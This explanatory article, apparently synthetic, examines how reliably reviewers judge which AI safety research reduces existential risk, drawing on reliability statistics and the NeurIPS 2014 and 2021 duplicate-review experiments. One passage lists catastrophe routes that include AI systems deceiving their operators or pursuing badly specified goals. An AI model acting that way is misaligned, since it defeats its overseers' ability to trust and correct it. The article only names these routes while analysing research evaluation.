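# How reliably experts judge which AI research reduces existential risk

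## What is being judged, and how agreement is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically damages humanity's prospects. Much of the research aimed at reducing this risk is called AI safety. The field includes very different kinds of scientific work. Some researchers study the inner workings of neural networks, some build tests for dangerous abilities, and some design training methods or draft policy. Money and skilled people are scarce, so foundations must choose among proposals, conference committees among papers, and researchers among projects.

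Most of these choices rest on expert judgment. Typically, a reviewer reads a paper or proposal and judges whether it lowers existential risk, and perhaps by how much. If two competent reviewers give very different answers, or the same reviewer gives a different answer a month later, what happens to the proposal depends partly on who read it and when. Statisticians have standard ways of measuring this kind of inconsistency, but applying them to AI research takes some care because a judgment about existential risk is an unusual thing to measure.

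### Scientific quality and risk relevance

A referee who judges scientific quality works mostly from the paper itself, checking whether the experiments support the claims and whether the result is new. Risk relevance is how much a piece of research should lower the chance of a catastrophe. It depends on claims about the world that the paper may never mention, and a correct and original paper can have no risk relevance.

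In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) tried to spell out what a judgment of risk relevance involves. They wrote a fifteen-question "x-risk sheet" for researchers to fill in about their own work. Answering it requires a view of how catastrophe would come about. Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight speculative routes, including the use of AI for weapons, systems that pursue a badly specified goal, systems that deceive their operators, and people gradually handing over so much to machines that they can no longer govern themselves. Two reviewers who agree on every technical point in a paper about detecting lies in language models may still disagree about how much it reduces risk, if one thinks deception is the most likely route and the other worries mainly about weapons.

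The reviewer also needs a causal path from the paper to a safer outcome. One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's example sheets covers adversarial training, a technique that makes a neural network robust by training it on inputs with small, worst-case alterations. The argument for its relevance is roughly that a powerful AI maximising an imperfect measure of what people want will find the flaws in that measure, much as an attacker finds the flaws in an image classifier. A technique that makes classifiers robust might therefore one day do the same for the measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede several weak links in this argument, none of which counts against the paper as science. The mathematical notion of a "small alteration" that works for pictures may not carry over to goals. The technique also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training more expensive, so companies may not use it.

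They also warn against requiring each paper to fix a specific failure. Failures in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, and such a rule would exclude work with diffuse effects, such as cheaper safety features or a better safety culture. They seem right about accidents, but counting diffuse effects makes the reviewer's job harder, since a resourceful author can connect almost any paper to safety culture.

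Research can also have side effects, above all faster progress in AI generally, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call capabilities externalities. One of their examples is training language models on human preferences, which may be intended to improve safety but can also make models more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Two reviewers can therefore disagree about whether a paper reduces or increases risk, as well as by how much. Quality scales usually run from poor to excellent, with no rating for work that does harm.

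Hendrycks and Mazeika do not combine the fifteen answers into a score, and they state that no single answer determines whether work is relevant. They do rate twelve research problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability, giving one to three dots on each criterion, and call the ratings rough estimates.

The lack of feedback is a particular problem. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but reviewers of AI safety research may wait many years for an outcome, and if that outcome is extinction, nobody will be left to check their judgments. The absence of a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about any one paper, because nobody can rerun history without that paper.

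### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* distinguishes two forms of it. Inter-rater reliability is the agreement between different reviewers who score the same application, and test-retest reliability is the agreement between one reviewer's scores for the same application at different times. Validity is the degree to which scores track what they are supposed to measure. Scores can be reliable without being valid, like the readings of a thermometer that always shows two degrees too much.

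A direct test of validity needs an independent measure of success. *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) points out that selection procedures often lack one, either because success lies too far in the future or because people cannot agree on what it is. Both problems apply to risk relevance, for which it is hard to name even a disputed proxy. In ordinary grant review, by contrast, some researchers have compared reviewers' scores with later publications and citations, while others, according to *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021), object that such counts miss novelty and rigour.

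Researchers mostly measure reliability. This is useful because reliability limits validity. If a rater's noise is unrelated to the truth, scores with reliability r cannot correlate with the truth at more than the square root of r. A reliability of 0.3 therefore allows a correlation of at most 0.55, though the actual correlation could be much lower.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word noise for unwanted variability in judgments, and they divide it according to where it comes from. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, apply the same division to grant reviews. Some invented scores for three papers, on a scale from 1 to 7, illustrate it:

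| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer X | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Reviewer Y | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reviewer Z | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewer X, a month later | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Reviewer Y gives every paper one point less than X does. This difference in harshness is called level noise. If both reviewers read all three papers, it does no harm, because they rank the papers the same way. But at most conferences and foundations, different reviewers read different papers, so a proposal assigned to a harsh reviewer is at a disadvantage.

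X and Z are equally generous on average, but they rank the papers in opposite orders. This is pattern noise, and adjusting for harshness would not remove it. In the last row, X rereads the same papers and scores two of them differently, which is occasion noise. With only one round of scores, an analyst cannot separate occasion noise from pattern noise, because the analyst cannot tell X's settled views from what X happened to think that day.

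(The book's own bookkeeping is slightly different. As Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) set it out, the square of pattern noise equals the square of "stable pattern noise" plus the square of occasion noise. "Pattern noise" here means only the stable part.)

The rating scale can produce level noise. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, describes studies in which people largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was when they rated it from zero to six, but differed wildly when they expressed the same judgment in dollars. A group that gave a four might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. The dollar scale had no upper limit, and participants had no reference case for what a given sum meant. The same problem can arise when researchers put open-ended numbers on the value of research. If one rater's values are all ten times a colleague's, they are using different units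 but still rank the research in the same order.

It is less clear whether pattern noise should be called "noise". In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony stresses the word "unwanted" in the definition and gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, at least one of whom must be wrong. Likewise, X and Z cannot both be right about how much Paper 1 lowers the risk, but both may have reasoned well. Z may think that catastrophe would come through misuse and X that it would come through a loss of control, and the available evidence may not settle which of them is right. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, Carole Lee (2012) argues that scientific reviewers can reasonably disagree about how to interpret and apply the criteria, and that low reliability does not show that reviews are arbitrary until someone works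 out how much of the variation comes from such disagreement. *Peer reviewer topic choice and its impact on interrater reliability* reports that grant reviewers differ in the topics they emphasise and in the criterion under which they file each topic, which may explain some of the variation. For example, two reviewers who both score "impact" may be scoring different things if only one of them counts faster AI progress as part of it.

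The reason reviewers disagree makes no difference to an applicant. Hesselberg and colleagues compare a review process to a thermometer, which one can trust if two readings taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the explanation. The reason matters more for choosing a remedy, because extra reading time may help a careless reviewer but will not make two careful reviewers agree if they hold different theories of the danger.

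### The intraclass correlation and kappa

For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = item variance / total variance

Item variance comes from differences between the papers, and the rest of the total variance comes from the raters and the circumstances. Suppose item variance is 3, level noise is 1, pattern noise is 4 and occasion noise is 2. The total is then 10, and the ICC is 3/10, or 0.3. In the simple model that Erosheva and colleagues use, the ICC is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal.

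Analysts use several versions of the ICC, and some leave out level noise. With the numbers above, those versions would give 3/9, or 0.33. The labels for ICC values also vary. An ICC of 0.75 is conventionally "good" in the paper by Hesselberg and colleagues but "excellent" on the scale that Erosheva and colleagues quote.

Yes-or-no verdicts need a different measure, because reviewers who guess will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

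kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers might sort the same 100 papers into those that reduce existential risk and those that do not, with each saying yes to 20. If they agree on 10 of the yes verdicts and 70 of the no verdicts, their observed agreement is 0.80. If each had assigned 20 yes verdicts at random, they would have agreed on about 68 papers (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The correction matters most when one verdict is rare. If each reviewer says yes to only 5 papers and they choose none of the same ones, they still agree on 90 of the 100 papers, but kappa is slightly below zero.

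In 2021, pairs of committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, disagreed on 23.0 per cent of papers. Chance alone would have produced disagreement on 35.1 per cent, which gives a kappa of about a third (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa but also works with numerical scores and varying numbers of raters. Like kappa, it can fall below zero, which can indicate that raters interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. The Unjournal's *Aggregation of evaluators judgments (modeling)* quotes an example in which one rater takes a crowded shop as a sign of success and another takes it as a sign of poor management, so their scores run in opposite directions. Reviewers could likewise give opposing scores if they disagree about whether a training method makes AI safer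 or merely more capable.

Comparing a kappa from one study with an ICC from another does not show which group of reviewers agreed more. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. They found a mean kappa of 0.17 and a mean of 0.34 for the ICC, which they pooled with squared correlations.

### What more reviewers can do

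An average over several reviewers is more reliable than one reviewer's score, because their individual errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the mean = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the example with an item variance of 3 and a noise variance of 7, averaging three reviewers' scores reduces the noise variance to 7/3 and raises the reliability from 0.30 to 3/(3 + 7/3), or 0.56. With ten reviewers, the noise variance falls to 0.7 and the reliability rises to 0.81. A funder would need seven reviewers per proposal to reach a reliability of 0.75.

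These figures are hard to translate into consequences, so Bartoš and Martinková worked out what they imply for a funder who wants the best proposals. Under the standard assumption that merit and errors follow bell curves, the proportion of wrong picks depends on only two things: the reliability of the mean score and the share of proposals that the funder accepts. For a funder who accepts one proposal in ten, with r = 0.3, their method gives:

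| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of the mean | Accepted proposals that are not in the true top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 31% |

A lottery would pick the wrong winner 90 per cent of the time, so even one reviewer is a clear improvement. With three reviewers, a fairly ordinary number, about half of the winners would still be wrong choices. Bartoš and Martinková assume that the scores are valid, meaning that reviewers would converge on the truth if there were enough of them. Where that assumption fails, the true error rates are higher.

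### Range restriction

An ICC can be low because the papers being rated are similar, even when the raters are not noisy. If raters with a noise variance of 1 score a mixed pile of papers with an item variance of 4, the ICC is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the same raters score a shortlist of similar papers with an item variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, although their errors are the same size.

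Erosheva and colleagues showed the effect with real scores for 2,076 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Across all applications, the ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34. They then ranked the applications by average score and recalculated the ICC for only the top part of the list. When they kept less than about 70 per cent of the applications, the estimate fell to zero. Part of that fall occurred because they ranked the applications by the same noisy scores they used to calculate the ICC, and selecting by true merit would have had a milder effect. But researchers often have data only on successful applications, and an ICC of zero among those is compatible with decent agreement across all applications.

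Reviewers can also disagree little and still have a poor ICC. Hesselberg and colleagues compared four Norwegian funders that all use a scale from 1 to 7. Reviewers at one of them, the Foundation Dam, gave the closest scores, on average 0.54 points from an application's mean. The same foundation had the lowest single-reviewer ICC, 0.18, because its applications received such similar scores that even small disagreements changed their order.

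This matters for AI safety because the available lists tend to be shortlists of items that have already passed a filter, such as well-known papers or grants that a funder has approved. Range restriction can explain a low ICC on such a list, but it does not make the decisions more stable. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that if a different set of reviewers would have reversed the verdict, the process is unreliable whatever the cause. Mistakes do matter less when the candidates really are of similar merit, but reviewers often disagree about whether they are. A reviewer who thinks one agenda on the shortlist is a hundred times as valuable as another will not accept that the range is narrow.

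### Errors that all raters share

Averaging reduces error only if the errors differ from rater to rater. Slides from the National Academies compare two sets of estimates of a quantity whose true value is zero. In the first set, every estimate is off by 3.16 in the same direction. In the second, the estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3.16. Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, so it is 10 for both sets. Averaging ten estimates from each set reduces the error to 1 for the second set but leaves it at 10 for the first, which would score perfectly on agreement alone.

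Reviewers may all overrate the same papers, for instance because they all believe in a research agenda that does not work. This is more serious than a mistake that raises every score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking intact. In the ICC, the shared mistake counts as item variance because it makes some papers score consistently higher than others. In the earlier example, with an item variance of 3 and a noise variance of 7, suppose that only 1 of the 3 units reflects real differences in risk relevance, and the other 2 come from a shared mistake unrelated to those differences. The reliabilities are still 0.30 for one reviewer, 0.56 for three and 0.81 for ten. But the correlation between the mean score and true risk relevance is 0.32 for one reviewer, 0.43 for three and 0.52 for ten, and it cannot exceed 0.58 with any number of reviewers. How the 3 units divide cannot be determined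 from the scores alone, so evidence from outside the panel is needed.

Reviewers can also turn independent errors into shared ones by discussing their judgments too early. Sibony describes a meeting in which the boss speaks first and everyone else drifts towards the boss's estimate. He recommends that people commit to their own judgments before anyone combines them. This protects against errors that spread through discussion, but not against errors the reviewers already shared. Specialists who trained in the same few places and learned the case for AI risk from the same few writers may well share many of these.

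## Two committees, one paper: the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

The most direct way to measure how much a decision depends on who makes it is to have a second group decide the same case independently. NeurIPS did this with real submissions in 2014 and 2021. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first committee accepted.

Reviewers in both years rated general scientific merit. Under the 2014 instructions, they assessed quality, clarity, originality and significance, and gave an overall score from 1 (trivial or wrong) to 10 (top 5 per cent of accepted papers). The 2021 form was much the same. Nobody asked reviewers whether a paper made a catastrophe less likely, so the results bear on risk relevance only indirectly. They are still worth studying because machine learning researchers were judging machine learning papers with real decisions at stake.

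### The 2014 experiment

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back on the experiment they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions, about a tenth, to be reviewed by two committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs (senior researchers who oversee the reviews of each paper) by hand so that both committees covered every field. Each committee assigned an area chair and at least three reviewers to each of the 170 papers, and the authors replied separately to each set of reviews. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not. The conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted.

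Four papers dropped out along the way. For the other 166, the committees decided as follows:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9 per cent. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5 per cent, so they did better than chance, but not by much (kappa = 0.33).

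The same table shows more disagreement when only accepted papers are counted. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. Repeating the review with new reviewers would therefore replace about half of the conference programme, while choosing papers at random would replace three quarters of it.

Rejections seem more stable than acceptances mostly because both committees rejected about three papers in four. Each committee rejected more than 80 per cent of the papers that the other rejected, but that figure would have been roughly 75 per cent even if they had chosen at random.

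The finding that about half of accepted papers would be accepted again rests on a little over 40 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share is between 38 and 64 per cent. Even at the top of that range, chance would decide more than a third of the programme.

Before anyone saw the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25 per cent of papers and Lawrence guessed 20 per cent. The median forecast on SciCast, a science forecasting site, was around 30 per cent. These forecasts were roughly right. The field was startled by the turnover among accepted papers, though it follows almost directly from the disagreement rate and the acceptance rate.

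### How much of a score belongs to the reviewer

Cortes and Lawrence also had about 6,000 scores from the whole conference, and they used these to look for the source of the inconsistency. Their model splits each score y into three parts:

y = f + b + e

Here f is the part of a paper's score that all its reviewers share, b is a reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and e is that reviewer's opinion of that particular paper. The fitted variances are 1.28 for f (item variance), 0.24 for b (level noise) and 1.27 for e. The variance of e combines pattern noise and occasion noise, which cannot be separated because no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

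Level noise makes up only 9 per cent of the total, which limits what a conference can gain by correcting for harsh reviewers. The NeurIPS chairs still correct for them, by subtracting each reviewer's b to get a calibrated score. The variance of calibrated scores is 1.28 + 1.27, or 2.55, which leads to the analysis's best-known conclusion, that half of the variation in these scores is opinion that one reviewer holds and the others do not. Cortes and Lawrence call the other half "objective quality". The model doesn't justify that label, because f, like any item variance, includes mistakes that reviewers share.

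The experiment offers a way to test the model, since the fitted variances imply how closely the average scores of the two committees should track each other. If each committee has three independent reviewers, averaging cuts the variance of e to 1.27/3, or 0.42, and the expected correlation between committees is

1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42) = 0.75

The observed correlation was 0.55.

Cortes and Lawrence compute 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), which is 0.502, and describe it as consistent with the 0.55. The agreement is a coincidence, because 0.502 is the correlation the model implies between two single reviewers, while the 0.55 comes from averages over at least three reviewers on each side.

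Cortes and Lawrence do average three reviewers' scores when they simulate the accept decisions. The two simulated lists of accepted papers overlap by 61 to 63 per cent, against about 50 per cent in the experiment. They note that this gap is within statistical error, and that their simulation may be too optimistic because it leaves out the discussions among reviewers, authors and chairs.

Sampling error is a reasonable explanation for the accepted lists, because the standard error is about 8 percentage points. It does not plausibly explain the scores, because with 166 papers a correlation of 0.55 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.65, well below 0.75.

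A better explanation is that reviewers on the same committee are not independent. They read one another's reviews, see the same author response and then discuss the paper. Suppose one reviewer finds what looks like a serious flaw and the other two lower their scores. The three scores now agree, and the model treats their agreement as a property of the paper, but the other committee may never hear of the flaw. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) describes this as a general problem with models of conference scores, which overstate how well a second committee would agree when discussion has brought the first committee's scores closer together.

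For the effect to lower the correlation from 0.75 to 0.55, about 0.94 of the 1.28 units of shared variance would have to be common to both committees, with the remaining 0.34 specific to one.

Two later findings suggest that discussion can produce this pattern. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, examined published reviews from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 in the first round to 0.33 in the final scores. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during the same stage. If discussion mainly helped reviewers judge a paper's worth more accurately, separate committees should have moved closer together too. The comparison has weaknesses, since it spans two conferences and most of the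 gain at ICLR came from papers it later accepted.

The argument for 2014 itself also has a gap. Discussion can explain the mismatch only if Cortes and Lawrence fitted their model to scores that reviewers had already had a chance to revise. If they used first-round scores, something else, perhaps similar expertise, must have made reviewers on the same committee resemble one another.

On either account, the 50 per cent figure for subjectivity understates how much a score depends on the particular reviewer, and about 70 per cent is closer. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) calculated from the observed 0.55 that the noise in a single review has 2.45 times the variance of quality, which makes one reviewer's reliability 1/(1 + 2.45), or 0.29. A simulated conference with that much noise repeats 50.5 per cent of its accepted list on a rerun, very close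 to what both experiments found. The 2014 scores and decisions are therefore consistent with each other, but neither fits the 50 per cent figure for subjectivity.

### Seven years of citations

Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistency is not correctness: committees that accepted papers according to the number of references they contain would be perfectly consistent and quite useless. They add that some inconsistency can even be healthy when errors are unavoidable, because a type of paper that one committee always misjudges still has a chance with another. (Panels of language models may have this weakness to a greater degree: Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, found that their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.)

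To get some evidence on correctness, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the 2014 submissions had been cited by 2021. They correlated the logarithm of each paper's citation count with its average calibrated score, using the logarithm so that a few famous papers would not dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, they found no detectable relationship (the correlation was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049). For the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, the correlation was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. One rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

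They conclude that the reviewers of 2014 were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones, but the data support this less firmly than it sounds. Accepted papers all have high scores, and this narrow range weakens the correlation between score and later influence. If the relationship among rejected papers, where the correlation was 0.22, held across the whole scale, and scores alone decided acceptance, the correlation among accepted papers should be roughly 0.15. The observed value of 0.051 is about two standard errors lower. This is some evidence that high scores carry little information about later influence, but range restriction alone would have produced much of the gap between the two groups.

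Acceptance also did not depend on scores alone. An area chair may have accepted a paper with a mediocre score because they saw merit in it, and such papers weaken the link between score and citations among the accepted ones. Citations are also a rough measure, as Cortes and Lawrence say. They measure attention from other researchers, and a method can attract much attention without being sound, let alone safe.

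### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more of a lottery, so that year's programme chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They chose a tenth of the 9,122 submissions at random, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split the reviewers between two copies of the paper. Each copy had its own area chair and senior area chair. This time nobody on the committees knew that duplicates existed. The programme chairs gave the copies identification numbers from abandoned submissions so that they would not stand out.

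When the first reviews went out to authors, 882 of the duplicated papers were still in the running:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 462 |

Authors withdrew the remaining 118 papers after seeing the reviews.

The 23.0 per cent disagreement rate comes from the 203 papers that only one committee accepted. The chance rate of 35.1 per cent is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average acceptance rate of 0.227 and the factor of 2 is needed because either committee can be the one that accepts. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time.

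Across all 882 papers, disagreement was slightly lower in 2021 than in 2014, when it was 25.9 per cent. However, 118 of those papers were withdrawn, so the committees could not disagree on them. Huang leaves them out, which raises the 2021 figure to 26.6 per cent and lowers kappa from about 0.35 to 0.31. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that the process had become neither clearly noisier nor clearly more consistent, which holds with or without the withdrawn papers.

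Many of the disagreements were mild. Area chairs could mark an acceptance as one they would not mind seeing rejected, or a rejection as one that could move up to acceptance. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0 per cent if we exclude cases where a committee had marked its decision as movable towards the other committee's. Split decisions on borderline papers are not very troubling. But the 16.0 per cent should not be compared with the 35.1 per cent expected from random decisions, because that rate would also fall if such cases were excluded.

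The chairs also asked area chairs and senior area chairs to comment on what the other committee had written about the disputed papers, and received comments on 99 of the 203. Respondents thought the paper could have gone either way in 48 per cent of responses, stood by the original decision in 45 per cent, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7 per cent. According to the comments, sometimes one committee was more lenient, and sometimes experts disagreed about the value of a contribution. In other cases one committee had made an error, missing an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had found. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

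One flaw in the experiment matters little. Some authors focused on replying to whichever committee seemed more favourable, which could have led the committees to different decisions. For 50 papers, they commented only on the copy with the higher score. The conference accepted only two of those 50 papers, so they can account for hardly any of the 203 disagreements.

### Agreement at the very top

NeurIPS gives its most admired papers a talk, either a full oral presentation or a shorter "spotlight". The first committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk and the second picked 25, with only 3 in common. If the conference had accepted only these papers, the other committee would have reversed 88.8 per cent of the acceptances. The two lists would have shared about one paper by chance, and kappa is only 0.08. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the first account of the results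 by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reports that each committee rejected outright more than half of the other's spotlights (13 of 25 and 13 of 23).

Part of this is unavoidable. The stricter the cut-off, the smaller the error needed to push a deserving paper below it, so overlap falls even if reviewers are no noisier about excellent papers than about ordinary ones. But Arbuzov and colleagues found in the 2021 data that lists drawn up from average reviewer scores alone would have shared about a quarter of their papers, compared with roughly a tenth for the actual lists. The area chairs and programme chairs who chose the talks also considered things like interest to a broad audience. Their extra judgment seems to have added more noise than information that both committees could recognise.

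A funder who supports only a few of many applications is like a committee choosing talks. An agreement rate from a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions would overstate how consistent such a funder's decisions are.

### Co-authors disagree as well

Reviewers spend a few hours on a paper and may misunderstand it, but even people who wrote the same papers together can disagree about which is better. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, taken just after the submission deadline. Those with several submissions could rank them by scientific contribution, and were told not to confer. When two co-authors ranked the same two papers and neither called it a tie, they disagreed about which was better 32 per cent of the time, compared with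 the 50 per cent expected from random ranking.

Authors disagreed with the conference at nearly the same rate. When an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, they had ranked the rejected one higher in 34 per cent of cases. Rastogi and colleagues take the two results together as a reason to doubt that papers have a single true quality, since authors should know it if anyone does.

This may go too far, because co-authors agree noticeably better than strangers do, which suggests that knowing a paper well does help. If opinions follow bell curves, opposite rankings in 32 per cent of pairs correspond to a correlation of about 0.54 between co-authors. Two single reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.3, would put about 40 per cent of pairs in opposite orders. The comparison is rough. Rastogi and colleagues left out ties, which makes co-authors look more consistent, but one person's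 papers may be closer in quality than papers picked at random, which makes agreement harder. Authors may also favour the papers they contributed more to, and the survey cannot separate that from honest disagreement about merit. They supplied only about 35 per cent of the requested rankings.

The survey shows that hurried or unqualified reviewers don't account for all of the inconsistency. It also gives a reason to discount researchers' confidence in their own work. The median author estimated a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, after reading in the question that recent acceptance rates were about 21 per cent.

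### Since 2021

No large machine learning conference appears to have run a third experiment. In October 2026, Huang treated the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements, and in November Arbuzov and colleagues suggested that ICLR run its own. The extra reviewing is an obvious obstacle. Duplicating a tenth of the submissions in 2021 added about 10 per cent to the programme committee's work, and NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, more than three times the 2021 total.

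The available estimates instead come from ICLR's public scores. They require a model, because each paper has only one committee. Huang simulated second committees for the conferences of 2017 to 2025 and estimated that they would disagree with the real ones on 20 to 25 per cent of decisions, with no reliable trend over time. Huang also tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS result. With four reviewers per paper, the usual number that year, the method gave 21.9 per cent disagreement, while the experiment had found 26.6 per cent. The simulated committees may have agreed too often because discussion had already made reviewers on the real committees more alike. The simulation also left out chance in the area chairs' decisions, which could also explain the shortfall.

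Arbuzov and colleagues avoid the effect of discussion by using first-round scores. They find that the estimated correlation between two reviewers' readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 at ICLR 2023 to 0.19 at ICLR 2027. Over the same period, the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. Through 2025, the correlation fell because papers' average scores moved closer together, not because reviewers of the same paper disagreed by more points. This is range restriction across a whole conference, although we cannot tell from the scores whether the papers really became more alike or reviewers became reluctant to give high marks. In a simulation that accepts 32 per cent of papers on first-round scores, 56 per cent of the accepted papers are accepted again in a rerun for 2023, and 47 per cent for 2027. Most of the drop in the final year came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews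 per paper, both of which organisers can control.

### Judging what a paper will do in the world

Overall scores say little about risk relevance, but each experiment also included a question about a paper's consequences.

In 2014 reviewers had to say whether a paper could have a major impact on part of the research community or was unlikely to have much impact. Cortes and Lawrence report a correlation of 0.27 between the two committees' average answers, about half the 0.55 for quality scores. Some of that gap is expected because the impact question allowed only two answers. Splitting the quality scale into a top and a bottom half would lower its correlation to about 0.4. The impact correlation is still lower than that, by a little under two standard errors, so reviewers probably found impact harder to agree on than quality.

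Among accepted papers, the impact answers correlated with later citations at 0.16, compared with 0.051 for the quality scores. Both correlations are weak and the difference between them is uncertain, but the impact question may have been more informative even though it produced less agreement. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily make a panel's judgments more informative, because a panel can raise its agreement by asking about something easier.

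In 2021, every reviewer had to answer yes or no when asked if a paper needed an ethics review, which is the closest thing to a rating of danger in either experiment. Reviewers who said yes could pick the concern from a list that included discrimination, privacy, legal compliance and inappropriate applications. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both.

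If all 882 papers are the base, the committees agreed on 843 of them, or 95.6 per cent, since neither saw a problem with the great majority. But two committees that scattered the same number of flags at random would agree on 95.0 per cent. With unrounded figures:

kappa = (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503) = 0.11

This is much lower than the roughly one third for accept decisions. If one committee flagged a paper, there was only a 13 per cent chance that the other flagged it too. The flags were not pure noise, because a paper picked at random had about a 2.5 per cent chance of being flagged, and random flagging would produce three or more matches only about one time in fifty.

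The numbers are too small to show that researchers agree much less about harm than about quality, and rare verdicts lower kappa in any case. If the committees' levels of concern about each paper had correlated as strongly as their quality scores did, at 0.586, and each had flagged the most worrying 2.5 per cent, they would have shared about five flagged papers. They actually shared three, a difference that could be due to chance. The flags do show that a single committee offers little protection when the aim is to catch a few problematic papers among hundreds, even if its members are no noisier than usual.

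Beygelzimer and colleagues blame the poor overlap on reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. Anyone asked to pick out research that matters for existential risk would face the same uncertainty, and probably more of it. Conference reviewers could consult written ethics guidelines and a list of familiar problems, many of which they could look for in the paper itself, such as missing consent from the people whose data it used. Judging relevance to existential risk requires a view of how a catastrophe would happen, and the review forms gave reviewers no reason to develop one. But a yes-or-no flag also forces people to choose a threshold, and two reviewers with the same worries may choose different ones, so a graded scale might have revealed more agreement.

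The flag also covered only possible harms, and neither year's form had a question on whether a paper made AI systems safer. In the 2021 form's section on societal impact, reviewers had to say whether the authors had adequately addressed the negative effects of their work, so a paper with no bearing on safety could receive the same answer as one that might prevent a disaster.

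## Grant reviewers in biomedicine and in AI safety

A grant reviewer must guess from a plan whether the work will succeed and whether the applicants can carry it out, while a conference reviewer can check a finished proof or experiment. Reviewers seem to agree less about the parts of an application that concern the future. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* reports the reliability of each criterion in the first stage of a two-stage competition. Reliability was highest for the applicants' productivity (0.50), which reviewers can largely judge from a list of publications, and lowest for their vision (0.35).

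However, overall scores for proposals are not obviously less reliable than scores for papers. The figure of 0.34 for one reviewer of an NIH application is close to the 0.29 inferred for NeurIPS in 2014. One possible reason is that grant reviewers know who the applicants are and can agree about their reputations. At NIH, reviewers score the investigator and the research environment alongside the project's significance, innovation and approach, then give an "overall impact" score from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). That score covers scientific importance and the chance of success. Neither it nor the ratings of the other biomedical and social science funders discussed here measure existential risk.

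### Twenty-five applications, four panels

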